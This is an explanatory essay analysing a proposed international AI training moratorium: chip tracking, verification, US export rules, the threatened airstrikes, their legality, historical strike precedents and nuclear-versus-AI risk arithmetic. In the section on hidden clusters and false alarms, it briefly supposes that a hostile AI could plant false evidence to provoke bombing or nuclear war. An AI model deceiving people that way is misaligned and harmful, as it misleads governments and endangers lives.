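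These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Staff, builders or suppliers might talk, and smaller facilities need fewer of them.

### Inspecting known chips without giving away secrets

Once chips are in known data centers, inspectors can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the work the operator declared to see whether the results match. If they still have doubts, they can have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough, and since inspectors would check every chip, it would still work as the ceiling fell, though it would cost more.

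Yudkowsky wanted the large clusters shut down, which would make tracking GPUs simpler. If governments kept the clusters running for existing models, they would have to let rivals inspect working data centers, and inspections of that kind have long been a problem in arms control.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. To confirm a run's size, monitors might ask how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Monitors could also use the answers to work out how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which facilities do national-security work. Daley places AI data centers somewhere between missile silos and biological equipment in how hard they are to monitor. Silos are easier because they are large,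 fixed and used for nothing else. Biological equipment is harder because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The treaty against biological weapons still has no permanent system of inspection.

He worries that attempts to solve this problem will make it worse. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better tools for analyzing the data help inspectors catch violations but also learn secrets.

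Someone must also decide how much doubt is acceptable, which Daley argues is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments of the time could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number followed from seismology. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. American opponents of a full ban had pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though nobody knew how practical this was.

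A government could make the same kind of argument about a secret data center, and it would be hard to answer under Yudkowsky's premises. A few undetected nuclear tests would not have destroyed either superpower. If one secret training run could kill everyone, verification would have to leave almost no doubt, and present methods leave a good deal. A government that thought the danger was much lower could accept a register that would probably catch any very large project.

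Daley proposes testing the methods before negotiations begin. Scientists from rival countries would measure what each method can detect and what else it reveals, making it harder for opponents to invent technical objections later. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took scientists two decades. Daley also wants monitors to catch a forbidden run before it ends, because a developer can copy the model as soon as it is finished.

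The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that counting and capping suit weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, including chips, factories, talent and energy. This argument helps explain why a government might refuse to let anyone count its chips, since the same chips are useful to its companies, scientists and armed forces, but it doesn't show that counting them is impossible.

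### The police-state objection

In *AI doomers will doom us*, Vivek Haldar objects to what such a system would do to everyone else. He argues that the demand to look inside every data center would lead to much wider surveillance. Manufacturers would have to build GPUs that report forbidden work to the authorities. Because people can also train AI on ordinary processors, governments would have to watch those too and ban encryption that hid what a computer was doing. They would need monitors in every chip factory, and to find secret factories and data centers, they would have to watch electricity use and much of the rest of industry. Haldar expects the body in charge to escape democratic control and ban other technologies it thought dangerous. He complains that Yudkowsky's interviewers never asked about any of this.

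The usual reply is that only large concentrations of chips matter. Ten thousand H100s cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and by the 2023 estimate, no more than about 1,300 data centers have enough power to run them. Inspecting those data centers doesn't require reading a student's files. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and audit banks without watching every citizen. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the Chip Security Act, adds that timed signals protect privacy because they show roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing.

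This is a good reply to Haldar at the start of a moratorium, but it gets weaker as the ceiling falls. At a ceiling of 100 H100s, the authorities would want to monitor tens of thousands of sites, many of them universities and ordinary companies. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement goes as low as 16 H100s. If gaming cards were ever enough to train dangerous models, governments would have to choose between Haldar's police state and a ban they could not enforce. How soon that might happen depends on how fast algorithms improve.

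Haldar would rather trust scientists to regulate themselves. He cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and writes that they did this without involving the government. But the following year, the US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules for the research it funded. His other example, the control of nuclear weapons, depends even more on governments and includes international inspections of civilian nuclear plants.

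### What governments track in late 2026

No government keeps a register of all AI chips. The United States comes closest through its export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license to send the most advanced chips to China. BIS uses trade data, intelligence, industry tips and some checks abroad to find out whether chips have been diverted. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the bureau could not reliably tell where chips end up after the first export.

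The controls have loosened in some ways and tightened in others. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency no longer presumes that it will refuse licenses for certain chips to China and instead reviews each application separately. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a license to supply a company headquartered in China even if the chips go to another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

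That left Chinese companies free to rent computing power in other people's data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the data center's owner later starts serving such customers. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. Because of the risk of smuggling, the rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

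"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 of these units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days. The limit also applies to the combined total of linked data centers, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between them.

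The rule's limit is close in size to what a moratorium would need, and less than a tenth of what satellites can reliably detect. But the rule relies on what sellers know about their customers. It also restricts who may use the chips without limiting what they train, so an American company may rent a hundred thousand H100s and train whatever it likes. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the aim as stopping others from getting around existing restrictions while promoting American technology around the world.

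The Chip Security Act would add location checks, but it is not yet law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In June Representative Bill Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the House version of the annual defense bill. By mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering for the Senate version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to publish the final text of the defense bill in December.

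The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters who asked about it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little by itself, because a GPU in Singapore may be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

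Lawmakers have softened the bill since 2025. The Commerce Department would have a year, up from 180 days, to require location checks or other security measures, and could accept inspections or a company's own assurances in place of timed signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so owners could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also wants to make the record of chips compulsory, since it could later help verify a treaty.

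In the June version, that record would be a poor start for Yudkowsky's register because it would cover only chips outside the United States. Many of the largest training runs take place inside the country, where the bill's rules do not apply. The bill also does not direct the Commerce Department to require a remote off switch for chips. Its sponsors want to keep American chips away from China and sell more of them to everyone else.

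## How the threat against countries outside the agreement was meant to work

A chip register and inspections depend on governments cooperating. Yudkowsky did not expect all of them to, and he thought a ban that needed every country's consent could never work. He therefore wanted the participating countries to stop the others from carrying out large AI training runs, by force if everything else failed.

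### From a declared red line to an airstrike

Yudkowsky outlined this plan in a few sentences in TIME and explained it in notes he posted soon afterwards. A group of powerful states, some of them with nuclear weapons, would ban large training runs at home and announce that they regarded a large GPU cluster anywhere else as a threat to their survival. If their intelligence services found a state outside the agreement building one, the group would press its government to stop. If it refused, the group would destroy the cluster with conventional weapons, even if the state threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

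The essay goes from the intelligence report to the willingness to bomb without mentioning diplomatic pressure. MIRI researchers added this step in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They treat narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after all diplomacy has failed, and say that force should stop once the threat is gone.

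Yudkowsky wrote of a country that "is building" a GPU cluster. The timing matters because a large cluster can finish a forbidden run within days, so a coalition that waited for proof would probably act too late. It would have to decide during construction whether to act. Construction usually takes many months for a large data center, which would leave time for diplomacy, but outsiders could not yet be sure what the owners meant to do with the chips.

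### What Yudkowsky meant by the risk of a nuclear exchange

Some readers thought Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons. According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching the technology.

Yudkowsky replied that the only nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the country under attack. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He added that if he had wanted nuclear strikes, he would have said so very clearly, because nobody should be vague about such things.

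His wording in TIME fits this explanation, since he asked the nuclear powers to "run some risk of nuclear exchange", not to start one. But the misreading is understandable, because in the same sentence he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, without saying who might begin it.

Without such a clause, any country with nuclear weapons could exempt itself from the ban by threatening to use them. Whether the risk is worth running depends mainly on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

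### Why the threat had to be public

In Yudkowsky's example, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs might kill everyone, but Russia does not. Russia starts building a GPU cluster and promises to answer any attack with nuclear weapons. If the three allies really believe their people will die otherwise, they will bomb the cluster anyway. The worst outcome would be for Russia to go ahead because it expected them to back down, so they should tell Russia well in advance what they believe and what they will do. Yudkowsky pointed out that the allies should give this warning even if they are wrong about AI, because what matters to Russia is how they will act.

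He added that such a lack of clarity had started both world wars. The First World War is a fair example, since many historians think Germany might have been more cautious in July 1914 if Britain had said early that it would fight. The Second fits less well. Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, but Hitler invaded in September anyway, partly because Britain and France had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before and he doubted they would fight.

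How firmly it has to believe depends on what it could gain. Let p be the chance, as the non-signatory state sees it, that the coalition will really strike. If getting away with the project is worth G to that state, and a strike would cost it L, then building the cluster pays on average when:

(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G ÷ (G + L)

A government that expects to lose four times as much from a strike as it could gain from the AI should give it up once it puts the chance of a strike above 20 per cent. If it expects to gain ten times what it would lose, the chance has to be above 91 per cent. A government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals might well consider the loss of a few buildings minor by comparison.

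For this reason, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more on persuasion than on the threat. On the page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood the danger would want to join, because superintelligence would kill its own people too. They think anyone who expects countries to defect is imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They accept that such a leader might exist, but argue that even that leader would probably not want to test the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom if they had all said they would act in self-defense.

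This seems right for a small state that faces all the great powers at once, but it helps less with Yudkowsky's earlier example, in which Russia stays outside the agreement. Russia could itself promise a nuclear response to any attack on its territory. Both sides would then have promised not to give way, and stating the promises more clearly would not solve the problem. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

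### The same threat in reverse

One critic of the essay asked readers to imagine that China, convinced of the danger from AI, gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatens to bomb Silicon Valley's data centers if it does not. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1 per cent. American leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more demands from China and others. They would be more likely to speed up AI research, hoping it would produce a defense against nuclear weapons, and to hide data centers where bombers could not reach them. After six months, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

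The comparison leaves out an important part of Yudkowsky's plan, which is that the coalition's members would already have closed their own large clusters. A country that gave in would therefore not fall behind them, whereas China does not offer to stop its own AI research in the critic's story. The coalition would also make the same demand of every country, which makes it look less like the first of many. The critic had considered a coalition, but thought that a nuclear-armed country that had refused to sign and ignored all negotiation would react just as Washington would.

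Nuclear powers sometimes yield to threats. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba while the United States prepared to attack them. But the missiles were not on Soviet soil, and the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. A coalition would probably have to make concessions as well, such as security guarantees or access to existing AI models, but Yudkowsky did not suggest any in TIME.

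The critic also thought the threat would be wrong even against a country too weak to resist. If Uganda tried to train an AI to cure a disease that afflicted its people, foreign governments would order it to stop under a treaty it had never signed, and bomb it if it refused. One could answer from Yudkowsky's premises that a superintelligence built in Uganda would kill people in every other country, who had not agreed to that either. But this answer works only if the Ugandan cluster could produce a superintelligence. Most clusters above a low ceiling could not, and the coalition would be bombing them as a precaution.

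### Hidden clusters and false alarms

A government that expects an airstrike has a good reason to hide its data centers. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter describes how Iraq hid its nuclear program after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. He writes that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their facilities and to block heat that satellites might detect. It also taught them to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing, so they could rebuild quickly.

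Data centers are harder to disguise because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. Hiding them would also make a project slower and more expensive, which somewhat helps a coalition that wants to gain time. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out large secret facilities, and the threat of bombing would encourage countries to build them.

A coalition might also bomb the wrong building. The critic worried that an AI hostile to humans could plant false evidence of hidden clusters, just as false reports of Iraqi weapons helped cause the 2003 invasion. Such an AI might even want a nuclear war if it could survive one. It would already have to be very capable, but ordinary mistakes are common enough to be a risk without it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of a new US bombing campaign against Iran, an airstrike hit an elementary school and killed 150 people, 120 of them children.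 Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, writes that the targeting data was older than the school, which had opened a decade earlier. The school stood next to a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and nobody had checked the old data against recent satellite images.

Even with accurate coordinates, a coalition could easily misjudge what a data center was for, because the building looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model, running an old one or forecasting the weather.

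A government under suspicion could clear itself by letting inspectors in, and a refusal would be some evidence against it. But a government might refuse just to protect military secrets, and cooperating does not always prevent an attack. Iraq readmitted weapons inspectors in November 2002, and the invasion began four months later, before they had finished their work.

### Sanctions and the supply of chips

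The critic's other main argument was that governments worried enough to risk a nuclear war over AI would have many better options. They could spend billions or even trillions of dollars on alignment research. They could also impose sanctions on a country that would not join, restrict its internet access or cut off its supply of chips.

A supporter of the airstrike clause can agree to try all of these first, but sanctions often take years to have an effect and do not always work. Iran and North Korea continued to enrich uranium under heavy sanctions. A training run takes weeks or months, and a country that already has the chips can start one whatever its trading partners do.

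Cutting off chips is the most promising of these measures. A coalition that included the few places that dominate the supply chain could prevent most countries from building a large cluster. It would need airstrikes mainly against countries that already had a large stock of chips or could make their own. China is the obvious example, and it has nuclear weapons. The coalition would not need to bomb most of the countries it could attack without risking a nuclear war.

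### The law on the use of force

Yudkowsky admitted that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare that it would strike a country outside it. Under international law, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so a country that had not signed would not violate the agreement by building a GPU cluster. The coalition would need some other legal ground for an attack.

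Nearly every state has joined the United Nations, whose Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. The two exceptions are force authorized by the UN Security Council and self-defense against an armed attack (Opinio Juris, *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, 2025). Because the Charter also covers threats, the public warning Yudkowsky proposed could be illegal even if no attack followed. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be.

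The Security Council offers the clearest legal route. It can act against any threat to international peace, and its decisions bind all UN members. In 2004 it required every state, including those that had never joined the relevant treaties, to take measures to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could ban large training runs everywhere in the same way and authorize force against a country that defied the ban. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto such a decision. The coalition could lawfully bomb a smaller country if all five were members, but if Russia were outside, as in Yudkowsky's example, it would use its veto.

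Without the Security Council's approval, the coalition would have to argue self-defense. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack has begun. Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, says it may not without the Council's permission. Others accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen. The United States has at times claimed a wider right to act against more distant dangers, though Asia Times points out that neither the Council nor the International Court of Justice has clearly endorsed either kind of early strike.

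Even under the second view, a data center would be hard to describe as an imminent attack. In Middle East Eye's *Are US-Israeli strikes on Iran legal under international law?*, the lawyer Marko Milanovic explains that there must be clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and only a short time left to prevent it. A coalition could argue that time was short, since construction might be its last chance to act before a dangerous model existed. It would have much more trouble showing intent, because the country building the cluster would probably want medicines, profits or military strength. If the AI later killed everyone, that would not be an attack the country had planned.

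Iran's nuclear program was closer to the usual idea of a threat, because Iran was openly hostile to Israel and had enriched uranium almost to the level used in bombs. Even so, a writer for Just Security called Israel's June 2025 attack plainly unlawful, because Iran was not attacking Israel or about to.

According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, the United States told the Security Council that Israel was already in an armed conflict with Iran and that the US strikes that month were in Israel's defense. An analysis for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law supports this view and argues that a state in an ongoing conflict need not show before each strike that another attack is imminent. Yudkowsky's coalition could not claim that an armed conflict already existed with a country that had only built a data center.

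International law also has a plea of necessity, which can excuse an illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. This seems closer to Yudkowsky's case. The plea cannot excuse an act of aggression, but it might excuse something milder, such as a cyberattack that corrupted the training data. Some lawyers think such operations would not count as force.

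Governments might reinterpret these rules if they believed that a training run could kill everyone. They have also broken the rules before with few consequences. The UN Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Osirak as a clear violation of the Charter in *Resolution 487* (1981). All 15 members voted in favor, including the United States, but the Council imposed no sanctions. Farley writes in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* that the raid later became respectable, which probably made it easier for the United States and others to consider similar attacks.

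### Osirak, 1981

Yudkowsky himself cited Osirak as a precedent. Iraq bought the research reactor from France in the 1970s, and Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that Israel first tried many other ways to stop the project. It asked France to cancel the sale and leaked alarming stories to the press. Explosions hit the French warehouse where the reactor core was awaiting shipment, and assassins killed three scientists who worked on the project. None of this stopped the project, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun to operate.

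Yudkowsky wrote that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Many politicians have thought the same, and Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Researchers who have since studied the accounts of Iraqi scientists think the raid achieved less.

Reiter argues that Iraq was unlikely to get a bomb from Osirak. Estimates of the plutonium it could produce ranged from 1 kilogram a year, according to the CIA, to 8 kilograms, according to Israel. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. To make enough for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there every day and would almost certainly have noticed, and France could then have stopped supplying fuel.

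After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist who had been in prison, and told him to build a weapon in secret. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

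Reiter thinks the best defense of the raid comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium. The switch turned out to be very difficult, and Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraq was making progress. By August 1990 it had a working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and plans for a thousand more, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994.

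*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the attack set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also left Iraq with a slower technical route. Even so, ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War stopped the program. Allied bombing missed large parts of it because the allies did not know about them, and inspectors had to find and destroy the rest.

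Yudkowsky's main claim about Osirak is therefore doubtful. Israel may have gained a few years, but it faced a larger program that it could no longer see. A country that lost a big data center might similarly move its training to many small clusters.

### Syria, 2007

Israel had more success in Syria. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. North Korea had helped build it, and Syria is not known to have built another. Ramberg concludes that an attack can end a nuclear program if the country lacks the scientific capacity to restart it.

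Braut-Hegghammer developed a similar idea in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). After an attack, a country that has barely begun a nuclear weapons program may decide that a bomb is too expensive, but one that can already produce the material for a bomb will recover sooner, and the attack may convince its leaders that they need a deterrent.

This suggests that Yudkowsky's threat would work best against a country that has to import its chips. If the coalition bombed such a country's only large cluster and controlled the supply of new chips, one attack might be enough. A country with its own chip factories could replace the chips it lost, so the coalition would have to bomb the factories too or keep bombing new clusters.

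Israel did not publicly admit responsibility for the Syrian raid until 2018, and many analysts think its silence helped Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, avoid retaliating, because he could act as if little had happened. Under Yudkowsky's plan, a government that had publicly defied a coalition's ultimatum would find it much harder not to retaliate.

### Iran, 2025

Iran's nuclear program was far more advanced. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with heavy bombs designed to reach underground targets. Together, the two countries hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike as a precedent for enforcing a ban on superintelligence.

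President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Waatea News (2025) and many other outlets reported an early American intelligence estimate that the strikes had delayed the program by only "a month or two". In July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

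Inspectors also lost track of the uranium. Before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA is supposed to check such material every month but has not been able to since June 2025. The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). Much of the uranium is probably still buried at Isfahan. But according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), Iran stores most of it in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment if they could get into the tunnels.

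The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). But by September the war was escalating, and Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain (Al-Monitor, *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*, 2026).

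In August, officials and nuclear experts told reporters that the attacks had slowed the program significantly but had not ended it. More than a decade earlier, Ramberg had predicted that any country that bombed Iran would have to be ready to do it again, perhaps many times, unless inspectors could finish dismantling the program.

The inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening new attacks (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Later that month the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

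A supporter of such strikes can fairly reply that Iran is not known to have built a bomb, and that nobody can say how far it would have got without the Israeli and American attacks. The delay may yet prove long. But losing inspections would be particularly damaging to a moratorium on AI, because chips are at least as easy to move as cylinders of uranium, and a coalition that had bombed one cluster would need to know whether there was a second.

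### Countries with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked them. No country is known to have bombed the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state to stop its weapons program.

American leaders considered attacking the Soviet Union and China before either had a large nuclear arsenal. Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were among those who called for military action against the Soviet program in the early years of the Cold War, according to HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak*. Braut-Hegghammer notes that the United States later considered striking the Chinese program. The United States attacked neither, although it risked much less nuclear retaliation then than a coalition would risk from Russia or China today.

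States sometimes attack nuclear powers with conventional weapons. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025, and earlier that month Ukraine destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with drones. Neither Israel nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data center in a nuclear-armed state would not necessarily start a nuclear war. But Israel and Russia could absorb those attacks without losing anything they considered vital. A government that refused to join the moratorium because it thought its future depended on superintelligence might consider its largest cluster vital.

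## Weighing the risk of nuclear war against the risk from AI

Yudkowsky ranks extinction by AI as worse than a full nuclear exchange, which is fairly easy to accept because a nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors. But governments can only make each outcome more or less likely, not choose between them, and a threat to bomb data centers might greatly increase the chance of nuclear war while doing little to reduce the danger from AI.

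### The comparison as a formula

Suppose a government wants to keep expected deaths as low as possible, meaning the deaths in each possible outcome weighted by how likely that outcome is. The threat is then worth making when:

p₀ − p₁ > q × f

Here p₀ is the chance that AI causes human extinction if no military threat backs the ban, and p₁ is the chance if one does, so the threat reduces extinction risk by p₀ − p₁. The threat also raises the chance of nuclear war by q, and f is the share of humanity that such a war would kill. The extinction term needs no similar factor because extinction kills everyone.

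To estimate q, a government has to guess at several other things. Imagine a one-in-five chance that a nuclear-armed country defies the ban, a four-in-five chance that the coalition then bombs it, and a one-in-five chance that the bombing leads to a full nuclear war. These numbers are invented, but together they give:

0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, or 3.2 per cent

There is very little history from which to estimate any of the three.

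### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Researchers have more evidence for f, the fraction of people a nuclear war would kill. In 2022 a team of climate and food scientists modelled wars of different sizes. In the largest, 4,400 warheads hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and three European countries. The explosions kill 360 million people. Soot from the burning cities then blocks sunlight for years, and crop production falls by about 90 per cent at its worst. By the end of the second year, 5.3 billion people have no food. Counting both groups, about 85 per cent of the 6.7 billion people in the model would die.

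Smaller nuclear wars would kill fewer people. The team's figures imply that a war between India and Pakistan would kill about 4 per cent of humanity if they used 100 small bombs, and about 40 per cent if they used 500 larger ones.

These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and adapt only in limited ways. Researchers who assume continued trade and rapid adaptation conclude that the world could avoid many of the famine deaths, perhaps all of them. If it avoided all of them, the largest war would kill 360 million people, or 5.4 per cent of the population.

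Scientists also disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the climate, which depends largely on how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that researchers at universities and civilian laboratories mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the US nuclear weapons laboratories doubt it. The US Congress ordered a review by the National Academies, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee largely avoided taking sides and found uncertainty at every step from the explosions to the famine. The review's scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the 2022 model. A war that began over a data center might also end after only a few warheads had been used.

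### Three cases

The table shows the largest increase in the chance of nuclear war that the formula allows.

| Case | Cut in extinction risk | If war kills 85% | If war kills 40% | If war kills 5.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain doom, which the threat halves (99% to 49.5%) | 49.5 points | 58% | Any increase | Any increase |
| A 10% risk, which the threat halves | 5 points | 5.9% | 12.5% | 93% |
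| A 10% risk, which the threat does not reduce | 0 | None | None | None |

Someone who is nearly certain of doom should accept an enormous risk of war, as long as the threat works. The formula understates the acceptable risk because it includes people who would die in a nuclear war but whom AI would have killed anyway. Multiplying the right-hand side by 1 − p₁ corrects for this. In the top row, the threat would then be worth making even if it made the worst nuclear war certain, since 0.85 × 0.505 is about 0.43, which is less than 0.495. The critic who imagined a Chinese ultimatum to Silicon Valley accepted that the plan might make sense for someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs.

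The extra risk of nuclear war that a government should accept depends on how much the threat of force would reduce the risk from AI, as well as on the size of that risk. If the threat halves a 10 per cent risk of doom, a government can accept almost six extra percentage points of nuclear risk, even on the worst famine estimate. If the threat has no effect, the government should accept no extra nuclear risk, whether the probability of doom is 10 per cent or 99. Many readers nevertheless concluded that the whole dispute was about the probability of doom. One wrote when the essay came out that greatly raising the risk of nuclear war made sense if that probability was above 99 per cent and was insane if it was below 20.

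So if the critic is right that ultimatums fail, the airstrike clause fails too, however dangerous AI is. A threat that every government believes reduces the danger from AI and keeps q small, because the coalition rarely has to bomb anyone. If a nuclear power is likely to defy the threat, p₁ stays close to p₀ and q grows.

With the invented numbers above and the highest death toll, q × f comes to 2.7 percentage points. So the threat would have to remove more than a quarter of a 10 per cent risk to be worth making, and nobody knows whether it would do that much.

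### What the formula leaves out

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent AGI. He tweeted in reply that enough people should survive to form a viable population with a food supply, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." He later deleted the tweet, worried that people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike.

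If future generations count as much as living people, the most important consideration is how likely each catastrophe is to cause human extinction. Suppose a full nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. A threat that halved a 10 per cent extinction risk from AI would then be worth making even if it made nuclear war certain, since it would remove five percentage points of risk and add only one. This reasoning strongly supports Yudkowsky's case, but it could also justify killing most people alive to slightly improve the chance that future generations will exist. Many readers will take that as a reason to distrust the calculation.

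The formula also ignores rights. It treats people the coalition kills the same as people it fails to save, and it doesn't account for whether those who would die in a nuclear war agreed to the risk. It includes neither harm short of death nor any good that AI might do.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Nobody can measure the risk of extinction, so governments would have to rely on judgment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. Respondents had to assume that someone eventually builds AI that outperforms people at every task, and 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

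Other questions in the survey asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent and the mean was between 14 and 19 per cent. A government that gave every respondent equal weight would use the mean, which is higher because some respondents gave very high estimates.

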